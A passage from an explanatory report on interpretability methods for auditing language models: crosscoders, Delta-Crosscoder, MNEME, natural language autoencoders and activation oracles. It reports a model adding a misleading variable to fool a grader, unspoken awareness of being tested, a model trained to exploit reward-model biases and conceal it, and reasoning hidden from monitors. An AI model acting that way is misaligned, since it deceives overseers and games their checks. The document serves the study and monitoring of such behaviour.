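Many of these candidates are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The original kind of crosscoder returned 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, because their base vectors were at most a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Most of these latents represented something the base model also had, which the paper attributes to two effects of the third term in the loss.

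They call one of these effects complete shrinkage. The third term penalises the length of each decoder vector, so the crosscoder may drop a feature from a model where it is weak. Suppose a feature always appears with strength c in a model. Training then sets the reconstructed strength s to minimise (c − s)² + λs, which gives s = c − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model is reconstructed at 0.75, but the same feature with strength 0.2 in the base model is reconstructed at 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of the strength.

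The other effect, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into two latents, one for each model. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of λz(1 + 1). The pair incurs the same penalty, λz(1 + 0) + λz(0 + 1), so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which each latent seemed exclusive to one model but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

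Their test for false exclusivity, latent scaling, measures how well a chat latent explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β that fits best over many inputs:

β_j^base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β z_j d_j^chat − x^base‖²

The test then computes β_j^chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divides the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. To find the cause of a false result, the test uses either the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed or the part it missed. The cause is shrinkage if the latent explains the missed part, and decoupling if it explains the reconstruction, because other latents then already cover the feature.

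BatchTopK avoids most of the problem by limiting the number of latents in a different way. It drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, about k per input. Splitting a feature then uses two of these places instead of one. In the comparison by Minder and colleagues, the latents that looked most exclusive with BatchTopK showed almost no sign of either effect. They included latents for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

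### Differences between unrelated models

Developers often release models that are not fine-tuned versions of an earlier one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use a crosscoder to compare such models. Two models can split the same text into different tokens, so that "1989" is one token in one model and two in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore paired matching stretches of text and used the activations at the last token of each. Their data came from 100 million of these pairs, half from web pages and half from chats.

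They also changed the crosscoder's design, because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features. Theirs reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model and shares the remaining 90%. Each model's reconstruction can use only the shared latents and its own. On artificial data with known differences, this design recovered more of the features exclusive to one model but usually gave more false positives. The false positives are predictable, because the design makes a fixed number of latents exclusive to each model, whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

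The next table shows the main latents found by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

| Latent | Model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | Strengthening it gave propaganda; weakening it gave more open answers about events such as Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Strengthening it gave claims of American superiority |
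| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS | Weakening it stopped refusals; strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Strengthening it made the model say that it was ChatGPT |

To check these findings, Jiralerspong and Bricken learned a direct linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent, and steered the second model with the result. A language model then rated how similar the effects were in the two models. Every latent in the table got the highest exclusivity score, meaning that its effect did not transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered with the Chinese and American latents on 30 questions each. The answers changed substantially in the latent's own model but hardly at all in the other.

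Earlier research had led the team to expect the political latents, but the copyright latent was a surprise. It is the study's best evidence that model diffing can reveal a behaviour nobody was looking for. This difference between the models is not clearly a failure, though, since a developer may want a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. When the team weakened the latent, the model rarely reproduced real copyrighted text. It mostly made something up, and its answers became much less coherent.

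### How many exclusive latents matter

Most of the latents that this crosscoder marks as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model had 6,553 exclusive latents. A language model could describe 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's well enough for the description to predict which texts activated them. It then flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, mainly by looking for signs of harm. From this comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken present only five latents with a clear meaning and a clear steering effect, four from Qwen and one from Llama.

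Most of the flagged latents concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar latents often appeared on both lists. The two models also refused harmful requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal features. Even the highest exclusivity score doesn't rule this out. The latents with that score included one for descriptions of hiking trails in Llama and one for the web framework Django in Qwen.

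The results also vary between training runs. Across five runs of the new design, with different random starting points and numbers of reserved latents, the main Chinese latent appeared in all five and the American latent in four. Of three runs with 5% of latents reserved, a latent for Taiwan appeared in two and a latent for the origins of COVID-19 in only one. An ordinary crosscoder found a broad version of the Chinese latent, but 1,897 other latents ranked as more exclusive, so a reviewer who stopped after the first thousand would have missed it.

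Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method as a first screen and testing every lead afterwards. Their flagging step may miss some unknown failures because it relies mainly on a list of familiar harms. A latent for a new kind of mistake might not look harmful from its description.

### Delta-Crosscoder on planted behaviour

Crosscoders have more trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which may change only a few weak features. Features common to both models account for most of the reconstruction loss, so they take up most of the active latents. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

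‖(x^B − x^A) − Σ z_j (d_j^B − d_j^A)‖², summed over the latents not marked as shared

Only 20% of the latents are marked as shared. To make the differences easier to find, the team included each model's answers to 100,000 general prompts in the training texts. They also included the fine-tuning data when they had it, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with planted behaviours. Two held false beliefs, such as that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, and six showed emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers examined only the three latents ranked most specific to fine-tuning. They counted a success if a latent's link to the planted behaviour showed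 both in steering and in the texts that activated it.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that also sets aside shared latents succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures). The gain over other crosscoders is large, but the people judging success knew what they had planted.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a model on which the method finds nothing useful, which most readers would call a miss. In most of their tests, only the top latent of the three had a causal effect, so about two-thirds of the returned latents were false leads. Ruling these out takes a tester little work because the list has only three latents.

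They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama. Every latent's length ratio was between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

A blind test gave a more modest result. A language model saw a latent's top texts and some steered answers, and had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught without being told its subject. The Activation Difference Lens, an alternative that needs no dictionary of latents, translates differences between activations into words, and an AI agent then questions the model to refine its guesses. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false beliefs. Both had perfect scores on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on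 the liking for cats. Delta-Crosscoder therefore found no more than the Activation Difference Lens, and its advantage is that it needs no conversation with the model.

### What steering can confirm

Steering shows what happens when someone forces a latent to be more or less active, but it doesn't show how the model behaves without steering. Llama gave a balanced answer about the United States until Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the American latent, so the steered answers are no evidence that Llama's users normally receive similar ones. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square even without steering. That refusal is evidence of how Qwen behaves on its own, and the steering result helps to explain it.

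A latent can also cause a behaviour without being new to the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues steered an original model with the latent for the false belief about cakes, and the model began to endorse the belief. The same happened with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing feature more active, so a latent at the top of the exclusivity ranking isn't necessarily missing from the original model.

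Weak or unclear effects are harder to interpret. The latent for the model's liking for cats activated on cat words and on number sequences like those used in fine-tuning, but steering with it on general prompts had little consistent effect. Weakening the latent did remove the preference when the team asked the model directly about its favourite animals. A tester who didn't know about the preference would have had no reason to ask that question and might have discarded the latent.

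### Side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, use a crosscoder to predict where a change to a model has done damage. One such change is unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge and may also harm its knowledge of related subjects. Their method, MNEME, works without the data used to make the change:

1. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on general text or chats from the original and changed models.
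2. It measures whether each latent became stronger or weaker, using decoder lengths or a form of latent scaling.
3. A language model describes each latent from the texts that activate it.
4. The descriptions are sorted by a language model into categories, which the team compares with the side effects that tests reveal.

After unlearning of hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security in three models, MNEME's categories matched the affected subjects of a broad exam 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random selection. The team formed the categories without consulting the exam's subjects, so the agreement is evidence that changes in activations can predict changes in performance. The next table shows accuracy in the other tests. GPT-4o's guesses were based only on the subject of the fine-tuning.

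| What MNEME had to predict | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam subjects harmed by training on insecure code | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Harmful behaviour after training on insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Harmful behaviour after training on ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Harmful behaviour after training on ordinary instructions | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

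In the exam test, MNEME's precision was 91.5% but its recall was 63.0%, so it missed more than a third of the harmed subjects. For harmful behaviour after training on insecure code, the paper gives an accuracy of 68.2% in its results but 50% in its introduction, which would be no better than chance.

The tests of harmful behaviour also provide little evidence about false positives. For insecure code, Kassem and colleagues report perfect precision and a recall equal to the accuracy. This is possible only if every case in the test was a true side effect, in which case a method that always predicted harm would score 100%. The test counts how many latents related to harmful behaviour became stronger. Interpreting that count also requires knowing how many unrelated latents became stronger, since fine-tuning might strengthen most latents in the dictionary.

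For the model trained on ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did slightly better without access to the model's activations. GPT-4o's own training data may have included evidence that such training can weaken safety behaviour. MNEME is likely to be more useful where the side effects are less predictable, as they were with insecure code. Even there, Kassem and colleagues describe its findings as correlations. However, retraining a model on texts that strongly activated the affected latents partly reversed the side effects, which makes a causal link more plausible.

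## Translating activations into text during audits

A crosscoder's latents come without labels, so a person or a language model has to infer what each one means from the texts that activate it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step by turning a single activation vector into a short English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had already used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release.

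### Training on the round trip

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer takes an activation h from the model under study and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

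Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but a fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model might be thinking about at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the answers. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

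In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor can use them to closely recover the original vector. The reconstructor continues to train on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their training uses no ground-truth descriptions of activations, although guesses from Opus 4.5 influence their initial training.

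### One activation from a couplet

The team gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The verbalizer described a humorous verse about an animal and suggested endings such as "the habit of a rabbit". The model then ended its couplet with "rabbit", matching the suggested rhyme. The description also contained a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

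To test whether the rabbit part of the description mattered, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the team steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. About half of the attempts worked, and some produced garbled lines. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, so the reconstruction may miss part of the plan, or the plan may have its main effect at another layer.

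The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

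### Explaining strange behaviour in Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other.

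This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The team suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and later found such examples. The training data is strong corroboration because it does not depend on the NLA.

In another case, testers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how features from a sparse autoencoder contribute to an answer, also showed the model relying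 more on its earlier calculation than on the tool's result.

In both cases, people had already seen the behaviour, and the NLA helped to explain it. Later audits came somewhat closer to discovering something new. Anthropic's researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the script could see the broken rule, but the NLA's descriptions also suggested that the model meant the variable to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs found similar reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

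### Unspoken signs that a test is under way

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Developers usually detect this evaluation awareness when the model mentions it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It declined without voicing any suspicion, but an NLA description called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

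To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model check the NLA descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a response if at least one description contained such a reference. These labels matched the researchers' judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

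Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The check also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were discussions about designing evaluations.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strong the model's suspicion was. If positive descriptions were spread evenly across responses, only 0.6% of all descriptions would need to be positive to flag 26% of responses, because each response has 50 descriptions and one positive is enough to flag it. The method can also miss explicit suspicion, as in the blackmail test, where the model's output expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage that expressed it, and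 even the descriptions of neighboring tokens gave no sign of it.

The team can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

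These checks don't establish whether the model under study recognised the test or only the verbalizer did. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can also recognise benchmark questions. If an activation contains enough information about the prompt, the verbalizer might recognise the benchmark even if the model under study had not. More realistic prompts would lower the rate in that case too, and after steering, the verbalizer may only be describing the direction that the team added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer that sees only one activation is poorly placed to make such inferences. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that descriptions can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

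### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The team also tested NLAs on a model with a planted motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

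An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented reward model biases. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA descriptions of the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

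Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most investigations with an NLA still failed. At a 13% success rate, a developer would need about five independent runs for an even chance of at least one win, and would still have to work out which report was right.

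The NLA's training texts did not mention the invented study, so the agent was not just finding it in those texts. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study. This design is reasonable because an auditor can also start the verbalizer as a copy of the real model being audited.

The choice of layer is a bigger concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The team also changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the game to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

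NLAs mainly helped the agents connect a habit they had already seen with the motive behind it. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When the agents could search the original training documents alone, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### How an invented detail can help reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, one description for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Such mistakes can survive training because the reward depends only on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation.

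Lek and colleagues make this precise. If all activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes z. If those activations are nearly identical, μ(z) has a length close to 1 and the error is close to 0. Whether z is true doesn't enter the formula. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean court history and for nothing else. The reconstructor would learn to respond with the typical activation for Korean court history, and the description would earn a good reward even when the king was absent.

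Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that every statement in a description is correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each statement separately.

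Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check statements from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the original texts. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about names or quotations, and most false statements were still related to the subject. Deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but related statement did more harm than deleting a false and unrelated one, as you would expect if a wrong detail can still carry useful information. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

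True statements in a description were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads descriptions for repeated themes and looks for outside evidence before trusting a specific claim. They found little sign that the descriptions carry hidden information in their exact wording, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE.

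Outside tests of the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models were less favourable. Lek and colleagues found that between 76% and 93% of the statements in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three invented names instead, but it correctly indicated that someone's real name was about to appear. Two of the invented surnames, Gellell and Ellzell, resembled Grizzell.

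The 76% to 93% is the share of statements that the text doesn't support, and some of those may still be true of the model. For example, "The next line will end in rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text so far contained no rabbit, although it might describe the model's plan correctly. The statements an auditor cares about most are often of this kind, and the auditor can't tell whether they are true by comparing them with the text.

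Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, a combined measure of unsupported statements and writing defects rose along with the FVE.

A further experiment suggests that an NLA's starting point greatly affects how plausible its descriptions are, even when reconstruction is about equally good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Zhang and Turner gave one NLA a normal warm start and taught another to begin with implausible descriptions. The two NLAs' final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's statements plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's plausible share had been 21% before the main stage of training.

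Descriptions became substantially more accurate when Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage that used a language model to reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only statements that someone can check against the text.

### Asking an activation oracle

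An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations instead of writing an open-ended description of them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. These consisted of questions about hidden instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activations. Each question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions.

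One test used 20 models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the model followed hidden instructions in an encoded form, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across three tests of secrets, the oracle matched or beat every other method based on internals, but on one of them a clever prompt worked better.

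In all three tests, the researchers asked a direct question about a secret they knew existed. They wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't suspect a secret word has no reason to ask for one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about the Russian replies, where it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to the user's supposed native language. A leading question also weakens the answer as evidence, because the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone.

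Oracles can also answer open-ended questions. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned one, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read the answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The agent did about as well with the oracle as with the Activation Difference Lens, which was also competitive with Delta-Crosscoder.

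Oracles also produce made-up answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and give no useful indication of uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes moved their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

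A correct answer may also reveal little about the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as anyone with the text could. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes separating the two steps: one model recovers a text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text. This makes it easier to see where an answer came from, but it seems less suited to finding information that isn't in the original text.

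Karvonen and colleagues tested this harder case with models that had learned facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. This is weak but real evidence that oracles can recover knowledge absent from the prompt.

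### From audits to monitoring

Using these tools as monitors is harder than using them in an audit, where researchers can choose a few passages and check each reading. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a conversation of 10,000 tokens could require generating five million. One way to generate less text is to average the activations over a stretch of the conversation and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that when their test model invented facts because a tool was broken, averaging made the invention easier to detect, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. But when the model was hiding a secret word, averaging diluted the signal, which was concentrated at the start of the reply.

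It is also unclear how well NLAs predict a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study on predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter what a model does. NLAs and several other methods that read activations gave no improvement over reading the conversation. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, training NLAs for longer improved some abilities but weakened others, including the ability to reveal how the model was solving a mathematics problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information, such as a backdoor's trigger, may be impossible to put into words.

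Anthropic is relying more on tools that translate activations into text, partly because its usual method of spotting problems, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated reader to inspect. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods that translate activations into text, but as of December 2026 the interpretability team does not consider the methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
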